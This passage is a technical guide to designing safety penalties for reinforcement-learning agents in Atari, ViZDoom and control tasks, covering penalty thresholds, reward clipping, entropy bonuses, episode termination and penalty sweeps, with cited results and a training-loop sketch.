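When the satellite earns points only in the target orbit, it can't earn any once a crash is unavoidable, so a penalty of any size is enough. In the second version, a satellite moving too fast to recover still earns points as it passes the right distance. In the third, some safe states score lower than some states that lead inevitably to a crash, because the satellite has to burn fuel and lose points to stay safe. Both problems also occur in games. A designer can often lower the necessary penalty by removing any points the agent earns during a fall, or by reducing the points it loses when it plays safely.

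In this theorem, "best" means best among the policies that never fail. If the long route in the two-route example is closed, the only such policy is to stop at the start, so an agent that never attempts the task counts as optimal. The theorem also covers only deterministic environments. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random disturbances as long as the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. Where the agent can't, they expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse.

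A penalty also cannot be set to produce a risk between zero and the full risk of the dangerous route. If the designer of the two-route example would accept falls on 2% of attempts, the agent could meet that limit by taking the short route one time in five. But it always takes the short route when P is 39 and never takes it when P is 41. At exactly 40, all mixtures of the two routes are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the one the designer wants. Massiani and colleagues show the same thing in an environment with two states, and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

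Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether a finite penalty is still sure to work with neural networks. A table stores each state's value separately, but a network shares its parameters across states, so a very low value for a doomed state can distort the estimate for the safe state beside it. They warn that a very large penalty may also lead to poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, even though the theory allows any larger one. They cite some practical support for using penalties with neural networks, from a Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods met the constraints and did better than CPO.

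### Agents that receive a reward for acting randomly

Some algorithms add a bonus for randomness, usually to encourage exploration. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the actions. The deep Q-network has no such bonus, but many other agents do. The factor that sets its size is the temperature, written τ here. With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

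exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

An entropy-regularised agent gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can therefore rule out violations, even in a deterministic environment. A large enough penalty can make them as rare as the designer likes.

The size of the penalty needed depends on the softmax temperature. Suppose the agent stands at the edge of a pit with one safe action and one that leads into the pit, and the penalty makes the safe action worth 10 points more. At a temperature of 1, the agent steps into the pit about once in 22,000 decisions. At 5, it does so 12% of the time, and at 10, 27% of the time. To keep the probability below one in a thousand, the difference in value between the two actions has to be at least about 6.9 times the temperature. Doubling the temperature to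 improve exploration without increasing the penalty therefore makes the agent less safe.

A simple remedy after training is for the agent to always take its most probable action instead of choosing at random. Massiani and colleagues prove that this policy is safe in a deterministic environment if the penalty is above some finite threshold.

Training with the bonus can even make this final policy safer. Near a cliff, the agent has fewer safe actions, so it can collect less of the bonus there and learns to keep its distance. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents to balance a pendulum, with a penalty of 90 if it leaned more than 90° from upright. The task reward drew the agents towards a lean of 40°, which was further than the motor could hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances, which had been absent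 from training.

The extra safety came with worse performance. In a second experiment, with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500, higher temperatures led to slower hopping, and some agents learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. These are small control tasks with explicit physical limits, so the size of the effect may differ in an Atari game. But they show that a designer who uses an entropy bonus needs to set the temperature and the penalty together.

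### The accident rate a penalty implies

The threshold formula also works in reverse. For any penalty, it gives the highest risk at which the agent will still go ahead. In the two-route example, the agent takes the short route whenever

f < 6/(P + 20).

If the short route is the only one, the agent can gain 16 points instead of 6, so it takes that route whenever f < 16/(P + 20).

| Penalty P | Highest risk accepted to save six steps | Highest risk accepted when there is no other route |
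|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 80% |
| 40 | 10% | 27% |
| 140 | 3.75% | 10% |
| 580 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 5,980 | 0.1% | 0.27% |

These figures are easier to judge than the penalty itself. If the agent loses 1 point per decision, a fall that brings a penalty of 580 and forfeits a goal reward of 20 is as bad as 600 steps of delay. At an Atari agent's usual 15 decisions a second, that is 40 seconds of play. The designer has therefore made one fall an acceptable trade for every 40 seconds saved, although a penalty of 580 may look severe next to a goal worth 20.

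A designer can also calculate the penalty from an acceptable risk. If the agent should never run a risk above one in 10,000 to save six steps, P has to be 59,980. On a route with exactly that risk, the penalty has a standard deviation of about 600 points per attempt, and most agents would take the route thousands of times before first receiving the penalty. A penalty that correctly reflects the designer's preference may therefore be too noisy to learn from.

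The implied rate is the highest risk of falling that the best policy will accept, so it does not predict how often a trained agent will fall. On a level where every route is safer than this limit, the best policy falls less often than the limit. An agent with poor estimates may fall more often, because it does not recognise which routes are too risky. The rate also applies to each attempt separately, so an agent that accepts a 1% risk on each of 100 crossings has a 63% chance of falling at least once.

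In a real game, the designer has to estimate the risk of each jump and the points the agent saves by making it. Rough estimates are enough to reveal a penalty that is wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that the agent receives the full penalty, which it won't if the training code clips rewards.

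## Building the penalty into Atari training

Even with a reliable test for falls and a well-chosen P, the agent may never receive the intended penalty, because standard Atari training code changes rewards before the agent learns from them. Some of these changes shrink a penalty or cancel it.

For a deep Q-network, the code repeats five steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the emulator carries it out for four frames in a row.
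2. The code adds up the change in score over those frames and clips the total.
3. It stores the old screens, the action, the clipped reward, the new screens and an end-of-episode flag in the replay buffer.
4. It draws a batch of stored examples and calculates a target for each one. The target is r + γ max Q(s',a'), or just r if the flag marks the end of an episode. An older copy of the network supplies the Q-values, which keeps the targets steady.
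5. It adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards the targets.

The buffer also overwrites its oldest examples, so an agent that rarely falls may have no falls left to learn from. The other problems come from clipping, delay, repeated actions and the end-of-episode flag.

### Reward clipping

Atari games award points on very different scales. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) compares Pong, where a point is worth 1, with Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth 1,600. The original deep Q-network clipped all rewards to the range −1 to +1 so that the same settings would work for every game.

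If the designer subtracts the penalty before rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, every penalty of 1 or more becomes −1. Suppose a pit contains two coins worth 5 points each, and the penalty P for falling in is 15. Without clipping, an agent that goes in for both coins loses 5 points. With clipping, it receives −1 for the fall and +1 for each coin, a gain of about 1 point, so it goes in however large P is. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this limit in Space Invaders, where clipping kept the penalty below the return the agent could earn.

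Clipping can also remove a penalty completely. If the agent enters the pit and collects a 20-point gem within the same four frames, the total is 20 − 15 = 5, which the code clips to +1, the same reward the agent would have received with no penalty.

"Clipping" also has two meanings. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* keeps only the sign of the reward, so a penalty of 0.5 becomes 1. Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes limiting the reward to a range, which leaves 0.5 unchanged. Both methods give the same result for whole-number scores, so a designer may not notice the difference until adding a fractional penalty.

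### Clipping the score before subtracting the penalty

The simplest remedy is to change the order:

r' = clip(change in score, −1, +1) − P × (number of violations).

The designer then has to set P on the new reward scale, because the agent receives 1 for each scoring event, however many points it brings. For a pit with a 10-point gem, a penalty of 1.5 is now as large relative to the reward as 15 was before. The penalty of 1.5 also keeps the agent out when the gem is worth 20 points, which the penalty of 15 did not. But if the pit holds two 1-point coins, the agent receives 2 for collecting them, which is more than the penalty, so it goes in.

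Clipping rewards also limits what the agent can gain after a fall. With γ at 0.99, a reward of +1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 100, so in a game without negative rewards, a penalty above 100 outweighs anything the agent could earn by falling on purpose. Most games give points much less often, so a far smaller penalty is usually enough.

The main drawback of clipping rewards is that the agent learns to score often rather than highly. A clipped Ms. Pac-Man agent gets the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet. In many Atari games this matters little. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports a clearly higher mean score with clipping than with the alternatives it compared, and attributes such good results to the design of the games, where collecting many rewards of any size tends to work well.

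A second form of clipping can undo this remedy. The original deep Q-network also clipped the error, the gap between the target and the network's estimate, to the range from −1 to +1. Clipping the error only slows learning if an action always leads to a fall, but it changes the value the agent learns if the fall happens by chance.

Suppose a jump ends in the pit one time in ten, P is 15, and no other rewards are involved. The jump is worth −1.5 on average. With clipped errors, however, the agent's estimate, −x, settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. In ten jumps, the nine safe ones each produce an upward correction of x, and the one fall produces a downward correction of 1, the largest allowed. These balance when 9x = 1, so the agent values the jump at about −0.11. A larger P makes no difference, because the fall's correction is already at the limit.

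The Huber loss, a common training loss, has the same effect at its usual threshold of 1. The designer can raise the threshold above P or use the squared error instead. Agents such as IQN, which learn the whole distribution of returns, largely avoid the problem because they represent the rare bad outcome separately.

### Rescaling and normalising

Dividing all rewards, including the penalty, by the same constant brings them into the clipping range without changing the best policy. However, if the penalty is large, this scaling makes the other rewards tiny. With a penalty of 580 and a step cost of 1, dividing by 580 reduces the step cost to about 0.002.

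*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested rewards that small in a simple game called Catch. It trained A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together, with 12 runs at each reward scale.

| Rewards multiplied by | Score, A2C | Score, A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art, the method in the last column, restored learning when the rewards were too large but not when they were too small. These results come from one small game and a different algorithm, but they are a good reason not to shrink rewards by a factor of hundreds without testing. Rescaling has no effect if the code later keeps only the sign of each reward.

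*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some early Atari agents set the scaling constant automatically, dividing every reward by the size of the first non-zero one. If the first non-zero reward is a penalty of 580 for a fall, such an agent divides every later reward by 580.

Pop-Art leaves the rewards alone and normalises the targets instead. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network learns to predict (target − μ)/σ. A fall with a large penalty changes both statistics, which would change the agent's estimates in every state if nothing else were adjusted. Pop-Art prevents this by changing the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer at the same moment:

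w_new = w σ/σ_new,  b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

The estimates, converted back to ordinary points, are then exactly what they were before.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested this with a task that resembles a rare penalty. A network learned to output numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a small step size, which limited the damage from the large target but made learning slow on everything else. Normalising without correcting the last layer allowed faster learning, but errors on the ordinary examples jumped after each large target. Pop-Art did much better than either.

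The researchers then replaced clipping with Pop-Art in an improved deep Q-network and trained it on 57 Atari games. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of them. The median improvement was only 0.4%, but scores rose dramatically on some games and fell sharply on others. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it rushed to shoot a valuable mothership. The clipped agent shot at everything that moved, and this safer play earned it more over the whole game.

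A later test used a single agent for all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a median of 110% of human performance with reward clipping and 101% without it. The baseline agent barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it. A designer who turns clipping off should therefore control the scale of the targets in some other way.

Another method squashes the targets so that large values grow more slowly than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that squashing had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, after it performed significantly better than Pop-Art. But squashing handles a large, rare penalty poorly. In the two-route example from the previous section, with a 1% risk of a fall and a penalty of 580, the short route is worth 10 points, the same as the detour.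 An agent that averages the outcomes after typical square-root squashing values the short route at about 14, so it takes the risk.

For a first attempt, it is best to clip the score, subtract the penalty afterwards and leave the errors unclipped. Pop-Art is worth the extra work when differences in points matter to the task or when a large P makes training unstable.

### Delayed penalties

At 15 decisions a second, 100 decisions take less than seven seconds of play. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 100 decisions away is discounted to about 37% of its size, so it has to be about 41 points to outweigh an immediate gain of 15.

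Discounting weakens a penalty relative to a tempting reward when the penalty comes later than the reward. If a coin and the pit beside it are both 100 decisions away, discounting shrinks both equally and the agent's choice stays the same. But if the agent would collect the coin now and fall much later, discounting shrinks the penalty more, and it may no longer deter the agent.

van Hasselt and colleagues describe agents with a γ of 0.99 as fairly short-sighted, since they only optimise rewards within a dozen or so seconds. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, raised γ to 0.997 for this reason in an agent that matched or beat human scores on 52 of 60 Atari games. At that setting, a penalty 100 decisions ahead keeps 74% of its size. However, the ceiling on clipped returns also rises, from 100 to about 333, so a designer who changes γ should check P again.

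The same agent uses three-step targets, which add the next three rewards to the network's estimate of later rewards. Each update therefore carries a penalty back three decisions. In Bowling, where a miss can come 50 decisions after the throw, the penalty reaches the throw in about 17 updates instead of 50.

### Repeated actions at the edge

Because each action lasts four frames, a character who walks 2 pixels per frame moves 8 pixels per decision. If he is 6 pixels from a pit and the agent chooses to walk forward, he goes over the edge before the agent can choose again. The agent has to learn to stop one decision earlier than a human player would.

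Many set-ups also include sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose. The current standard versions of the games do this with a probability of 25%, according to Farama Foundation's *Environments*. The emulator applies that chance on every frame. If the agent chooses to stop with 1 pixel to spare, a single repeated frame makes it fall, which happens a quarter of the time. With 3 pixels to spare, a fall takes two repeated frames and happens about 6% of the time. With 5 pixels, the risk is below 2%.

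A Q-learning agent takes these repeats into account, as it does the random moves on the lava grid, so a suitable penalty can teach it to leave a margin. But sticky actions are off by default in the vector environment, which runs many games in parallel, and in the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper. An agent trained without sticky actions may walk too close to the edge when tested with them.

Letting the agent decide on every frame would give it finer control, but it would then make 60 decisions per second instead of 15. To keep the same discount per second, the designer would have to raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.9975.

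### When a lost life ends the episode

The end-of-episode flag removes all later reward from the target. If the code sets that flag whenever the agent loses a life, doing so adds a penalty that does not appear in the reward function.

Suppose the agent falls, loses a life and can expect another 30 points, after discounting, from its remaining lives. If the game continues, the target for the fatal step is −P + 30γ. If the flag marks the end of an episode, the target is −P. The flag therefore adds a hidden penalty of almost 30 points, almost twice the visible penalty if P is 15. The hidden penalty is large when the agent expects to score well, small in a part of the game with few points, and zero on the last life, when the game ends anyway.

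The original deep Q-network used the flag this way in training, although its test episodes lasted for the whole game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) notes that two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, did the same. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that the flag can teach an agent to avoid death, since agents trained without it often struggle to learn what a life is worth. They still recommend ending episodes only at game over, because the flag's benefit is doubtful and a general agent should rely as little as possible on game-specific information. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework, found that the flag improved results in some simpler games. It leaves the flag off by default, citing earlier work in which the flag hurt performance in other games because the agent could not learn the true consequences of losing a life.

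Current advice is much the same. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* marks the option as not recommended. The vector environment offers a version that sets the flag but lets the game continue. According to its guide, researchers must report using this version because it significantly affects training. Clark and colleagues go further, arguing that results that use this information can't validly be compared with results that don't.

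Some software does not follow this advice by default. EnvPool, another library for running many games at once, leaves the option off, but the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper turns it on.

| Software | Clips rewards by default | Ends the episode on a lost life by default |
|---|---|---|
| ALE vector environment | Yes, by range | No |
| Stable-Baselines3 wrapper | Yes, by sign | Yes |
| EnvPool | No | No |

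A designer who has written a test for pits is already using information about a particular game, so that part of Machado and colleagues' argument doesn't apply. The designer still has a reason to leave the option off, because the hidden penalty for losing a life applies even when P is 0, which makes it impossible to tell how much of an agent's caution comes from P.

### Falling to escape a worse return

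Ending the episode after a fall can also encourage the agent to fall, as in the earlier *ROSARL* example. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and a goal worth 10 points is 20 steps away. Reaching the goal gives a return of −10. Jumping into a pit one step away adds a penalty of 5 points and ends the episode, for a return of −6, so the best policy is to jump.

In this example, the goal is the better choice only if P exceeds 9. But if the code clips the total reward, no value of P is large enough, because the fatal step then gives −1, while the route to the goal gives −1 for each of 19 steps and +1 for the last, a total of −18.

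The designer can also remove the incentive by letting the game continue after a fall, so that the agent still has to walk to the goal. This doesn't help on the last life. Removing the per-step penalty works on every life, and discounting still gives the agent a reason to hurry. Rewarding the agent for each step it survives is risky. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 per step is worth up to 100, so the agent would do better to stand still than to collect the 10 points at the goal.

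Clark and colleagues combined a per-frame penalty with a terminal penalty when they trained an agent on Mario Kart Wii. The agent lost 0.01 points for each frame it drove below 65 km/h. If it stayed that slow for more than 80 frames, the episode ended with a reward of −10. This equals the penalty for 1,000 frames of slow driving, so the agent could not gain by ending the episode early to avoid the per-frame penalty. It learned to finish first consistently, although the researchers did not test how much the penalties contributed.

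A related problem affects methods that only partly end an episode. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The training method gives each step a termination probability δ, which rises with the size of a safety violation, and multiplies the reward for that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

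This factor shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 4 for wasted power, for a total of −3. A minor violation with δ at 0.25 raises the total to −2.25, and a serious one with δ at 1, such as a fall, raises it to 0. Violations therefore reduce the robot's net penalty when it wastes power, and the two are likely to occur together because violent movements cause both.

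Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by making every reward zero or positive. Instead of subtracting points for wasted power ψ, they add a reward proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. This reward is largest when the robot wastes no power and shrinks towards zero as the waste grows. Because the robot has no negative rewards to escape, a violation can only reduce the return.

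The argument is sound, but its practical importance is less certain. A violation also loses the robot its later task rewards, so the robot benefits only when the penalties it avoids outweigh those rewards. The researchers did not train a version with ordinary penalties to see whether that happens. In an Atari game, an ordinary end of episode keeps the final step's penalty and removes only later ones, so per-step penalties are the main thing to check.

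### A training loop with the penalty in place

The listing below adds the penalty to a deep Q-network's training rewards. It runs the safety test on every frame. Game over counts as the end of an episode, but a time limit doesn't, because the agent could have kept earning points. Before a long run, the designer should trigger one fall by hand and check the reward in the replay buffer. If P is 15 and the fall earned no points, the stored value should be −15.

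```
set up the game: one frame per call, sticky actions at 25%,
                 no reward clipping, no episode end on a lost life

for each episode:
    s = latest four screens
    was_unsafe = false;  task_score = 0;  violations = 0

    until game over or time limit:
        a = random action with probability ε, else the action with highest Q(s,a)
        points = 0;  entries = 0

        repeat 4 times, stopping early at game over:
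            play one frame with action a
            points = points + change in score
            unsafe = safety_test(screen, lives, score)
            if unsafe and not was_unsafe:
                entries = entries + 1
            was_unsafe = unsafe

        s' = latest four screens
        r = clip(points, -1, +1) - P * entries     # clip first, then subtract
        store (s, a, r, s', game_over) in the replay buffer
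        task_score = task_score + points
        violations = violations + entries
        s = s'

        draw a random batch from the replay buffer
        for each example in the batch:
            target = r                             if game_over
            target = r + γ * max Q_old(s', a')     otherwise
        move Q towards the targets, without clipping the errors
        every few thousand updates, copy Q to Q_old

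    record task_score and violations separately
```

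## Measuring safety violations against task completion

An agent can avoid every pit by never moving, so the designer can't tell a careful agent from a useless one by counting violations alone. The designer also has to measure how the penalty affects task completion.

### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Violations during training | Running total over all training episodes |
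| Violation rate of the finished policy | Violations per test episode, and the share of test episodes with at least one |
| Task completion | Share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal |
| Task score | Average return in the test episodes, without the penalty |

The training total includes falls caused by exploration, like those of the Q-learning agent on the cliff. In an emulator, those falls waste only computing time. A robot may need repair after each fall, so for robots the training total can matter more than the final rate.

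The finished policy should be evaluated on both the average number of falls per episode and the share of episodes with a fall, because the average can hide large differences between episodes. If one agent falls ten times in every tenth episode and never in the others, while another falls once in every episode, both average one fall per episode, but the first falls in 10% of episodes and the second in 100%.

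It also helps to count how many times the agent tries to cross a pit. An agent that falls twice in 40 attempts has more violations than one that falls once in 4, but its risk per attempt is 5% instead of 25%. A penalty that only makes the agent attempt fewer crossings reduces violations without making it better at jumping.

An agent can score well without completing the task, for example by collecting many points near the start and never reaching the goal. The designer should compare both score and completion with those of an agent trained with the penalty P set to 0 and an agent that does nothing. If a penalised agent scores no better than the one that does nothing, it has stopped attempting the task.

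### Pitfall! and its built-in penalties

The Atari game Pitfall! (1982) shows why the score alone is not enough. The player starts with 2,000 points and three lives, and has 20 minutes to guide an explorer called Harry through 255 jungle scenes and find 32 treasures, each worth 2,000 to 5,000 points.

| Hazard | Costs points | Costs a life |
|---|---|---|
| Falling down a hole | Yes | No |
| Running into a rolling log | Yes | No |
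| Sinking into quicksand, a swamp or a tar pit | No | Yes |
| Fire, scorpions, cobras, crocodiles | No | Yes |

The game deducts points for the fall that Harry survives but not for the pit that kills him. Neither a life-counter test nor a score test detects both kinds of fall, so a designer who cares about both needs a separate test and count for each.

Since the agent's reward is the change in score, the 2,000 starting points don't count, and an agent that does nothing scores 0. An agent that runs into three tar pits without touching a log or a hole also scores 0.

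For years, deep agents scored around zero or below in the game. *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (2018) states that no earlier method had earned a positive reward without human demonstrations, while human scores ranged from 3,662 to 47,821. Its own agent scored above zero but relied on a hand-built detector that listed the objects on the screen.

*Go-Explore* (2019) reached an average score of almost 60,000. Its agent saved game states, returned to them and explored further from there, using hand-coded knowledge about the game. A second stage then trained a network to reproduce the best runs. *Never Give Up* (2020) claims the first non-zero rewards without demonstrations, hand-crafted features or manipulation of the game's state. Its agent received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

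*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) includes later agents in its comparison. It lists scores of 8,400 for Never Give Up, 12,446 for its own agent and 18,756 for Agent57, DeepMind's 2020 successor to Never Give Up. Two other exploration methods scored 0 and −3.

### Did losing points teach agents to stand still?

Machado and colleagues attribute the early scores to many simpler agents learning to stay put, because an agent that explores Pitfall! at random is more likely to lose points than to gain them. They add that some later agents could sometimes overcome this.

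Reward clipping makes the problem worse. *Go-Explore* points out that clipping can make a deduction as small as 1 point count as much as a treasure. Suppose Harry loses 1 point on each of three decisions and then finds a 2,000-point treasure. His score rises by 1,997, but the agent's clipped rewards total −3 + 1 = −2. *Go-Explore* multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead, so the same route earns about 2.

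The method needed a second change. The training code normally stopped an attempt if its score fell behind that of the recorded run the network was practising. In Pitfall!, this could end an attempt for losing points that the recorded run had also lost, so the researchers allowed a deficit of 250 points.

The agent in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* remembered routes that had lost points, learned to follow them and explored from where they ended. This fits the explanation, since an agent that rejects every route that loses points would never get far enough to find treasure.

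However, point losses can't be the whole explanation. Montezuma's Revenge never deducts points, and the original deep Q-network scored almost nothing there too. Treasure in Pitfall! is also rare, with about one for every eight scenes, so an agent exploring at random would probably have found little even without deductions.

Point losses do not always stop an agent from moving. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) started a deep Q-network from positions saved during human play. In Private Eye, where hazards deduct points, the agent collected most nearby rewards and dodged fast, unpredictable objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, where hazards take lives but not points, it collected nearby rewards but did not learn to avoid monsters. The two games differ in many other ways, but the Private Eye result suggests that an agent can learn from point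 losses when it also finds rewards.

Some agents probably stood still because of the point losses, but they would have struggled anyway because treasure is scarce. The later successes don't separate the two causes, because each of those agents also explored in a new way. A direct test would train the same agent with and without the deductions, and record the scenes it visits and the lives it loses as well as its score.

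If a game has rare rewards and the agent is penalised for falling, it may stop exploring after many falls without a reward. Training the agent on the task first and adding the penalty later reduces that risk but leads to more violations early in training.

### Sweeping the penalty

To see what a penalty costs, the designer trains agents with several values of P and compares them:

1. Choose values that grow by a roughly constant factor, and include 0. With clipped scores, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 5, 15 and 50 would be a reasonable start.
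2. Train at least five agents for each value, with the same amount of training but different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the program's random choices. Six values and five seeds make 30 runs.
3. Stop training and test every agent on the same starting positions.
4. Plot each agent as one point, with violations on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis. Use one colour for each P, and don't average the seeds before looking at them.
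5. Rule out any P for which another value gives both fewer violations and a higher score. Choose among the rest according to how bad a violation is.
6. Train and test new agents at the chosen P. The best of 30 noisy results is probably partly luck.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) ran a sweep of this kind in *HASARD*, using six first-person tasks built with ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and should avoid poison. In Precipice Plunge, it earns points for descending into a cave and loses health if it jumps too far instead of taking the stairs.

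Their penalty baseline uses PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and subtracts a scaled cost for unsafe behaviour from the reward. The scale factor plays the role of P. For instance, at a scale of 2, each poison item reduces the agent's reward by 2 points.

The task scores in the published sweep seem to contain an error. In Precipice Plunge, the score depends only on depth, and agents without a penalty scored 243. Yet the sweep lists 610 at a scale of 0.1 and 442 at 0.5. The code may have subtracted the scaled cost during training, then added back the full cost to recover the task score. Correcting for this mismatch gives 242 in both cases, close to the 243 scored without a penalty. The table below applies this correction, which is inferred from the numbers and does not appear in the paper. The row for a scale of 0 comes from the paper's main experiment.

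| Scale | Remedy Rush: score | Remedy Rush: poison items | Precipice Plunge: score | Precipice Plunge: health lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 243.4 | 475.6 |
| 0.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 242.1 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.5 | 23.1 | 242.0 | 399.1 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 196.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 204.7 | 1.2 |

In Remedy Rush, a penalty scale of 0.5 cuts the poison collected by more than half and lowers the score by only about 10%. Raising the scale to 1 removes most of the remaining poison but also more than half of the score. At 2, the agent collects almost no poison and scores almost no points.

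The same numbers can show whether training found a good policy. Any agent in a sweep can be scored under any penalty by subtracting the penalty scale times its cost from its task score. In Remedy Rush, the agent trained at a scale of 1 earns 18.3 − 6.0 = 12.3 at that scale, but the agent trained at 0.5 would earn 45.5 − 23.1 = 22.4. At a scale of 2, the agent trained at that scale collects nothing and earns about 0, while the one trained at 1 would earn 6.2. The agents trained at the higher scales were therefore more cautious than their own rewards justified. Training at a scale of 2 failed to find a better policy than collecting nothing, and starting from an agent trained with a smaller penalty might have avoided this.

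In Precipice Plunge, the agent loses about 400 health at a penalty scale of 0.5 and almost none at 1, presumably because it switches from jumping to taking the stairs. After the penalty, the stairs already earn more in total at 0.5, about 196 points compared with about 42 for the jump. The agent may still jump at that scale because of discounting, since a jump earns its points at once and the stairs earn them gradually. A designer who had tried only 0.1 and 0.5 might have concluded that penalties don't work in this task.

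### The same penalty on harder levels

In the main experiment, Tomilin and colleagues set the scale to 1, a value they call arbitrary, and trained five agents per method on three levels of each task. In Armament Burden, the agent earns points by carrying weapons back to its starting area and incurs a cost when it carries too much. The third level adds decoy items and 20 acid pits, which kill the agent and carry a large cost.

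| Level | Score without penalty | Cost without penalty | Score with penalty | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.68 | 109.3 | 5.47 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 99.6 | 7.59 | 6.20 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 118.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

On the second level, the penalty raised the score. An overloaded agent moves slowly, so learning to carry less also helped it deliver more. On the third level, the penalised agent delivered almost nothing, so its low cost of 0.05 is misleading without the score.

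Results also vary between experiments that should match. On the first level, at a scale of 1, the main experiment gives a score of 5.47 and the sweep gives 0.13. The correction above doesn't affect that figure, because at a scale of 1 the code adds back exactly what it subtracted. With differences this large, a small gap between two penalties is weak evidence that one is better.

Starting on easier levels may help keep the agent from abandoning the task. Tomilin and colleagues tested this in Remedy Rush with a method that adjusts the penalty automatically. An agent trained on all three levels in turn scored 18.82 on the hardest, compared with 6.65 for one trained for the same number of steps on that level alone. Its safety cost was only modestly higher, at 4.90 compared with 3.89.

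### Several hazards, several penalties

Each additional penalty multiplies the number of combinations to try. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows how quickly this search can fail. The agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each rule had its own penalty per step.

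The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for each combination and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Rules | Combinations tried | Agents that followed the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

All seven agents in the first search followed the marker rule, which hardly interfered with reaching the goal. The lava interfered much more, and most agents in the second search either broke a rule or did badly at the task. The difficulty a single pit poses for a designer therefore depends on whether it lies on the agent's route.

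A good combination may still exist despite these counts. A finer grid might have included one, and a single run per combination can miss a setting that usually works. But repeating the largest search with five seeds would take 1,715 runs. If the hazards are about equally bad, using the same P for all of them and sweeping that one number takes far fewer runs.

### Penalties of 1 and 1,000

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares a very small penalty with a very large one, using agents trained to follow a path that deliberately leaves the safe area. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but its lane extends only 1.8 metres from the centre. In the other, a four-rotor drone flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the permitted 3-metre ceiling.

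The penalty applied to every step outside the safe area, not just each time an agent left it. The researchers trained ten agents per setting with SAC, an algorithm that uses the kind of entropy bonus described earlier, and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The drone agents started from a policy that could already follow the loop, to avoid poor early exploration.

| Task | Penalty per step | Tracking error | Episodes without a violation | Worst violation |
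|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle | 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | None |
| Drone | 1 | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| Drone | 1,000 | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 0.004 m |

The vehicle's reward explains why a penalty of 1 was too small. At each step, the agent loses 50 × (sideways error in metres / 1.8)² points. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 points. Leaving the lane avoids that loss and incurs a penalty of only 1 point.

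By the same calculation, a penalty of about 8 per step would outweigh the gain from following the path out of the lane. The calculation leaves out the rewards for speed and heading and the time it takes to steer back, but it suggests that 1,000 was far more than necessary, which may be one reason the vehicle followed the path so loosely. The experiment tested only two penalties, a thousandfold apart, so it can't show whether 10 or 30 would have worked better.

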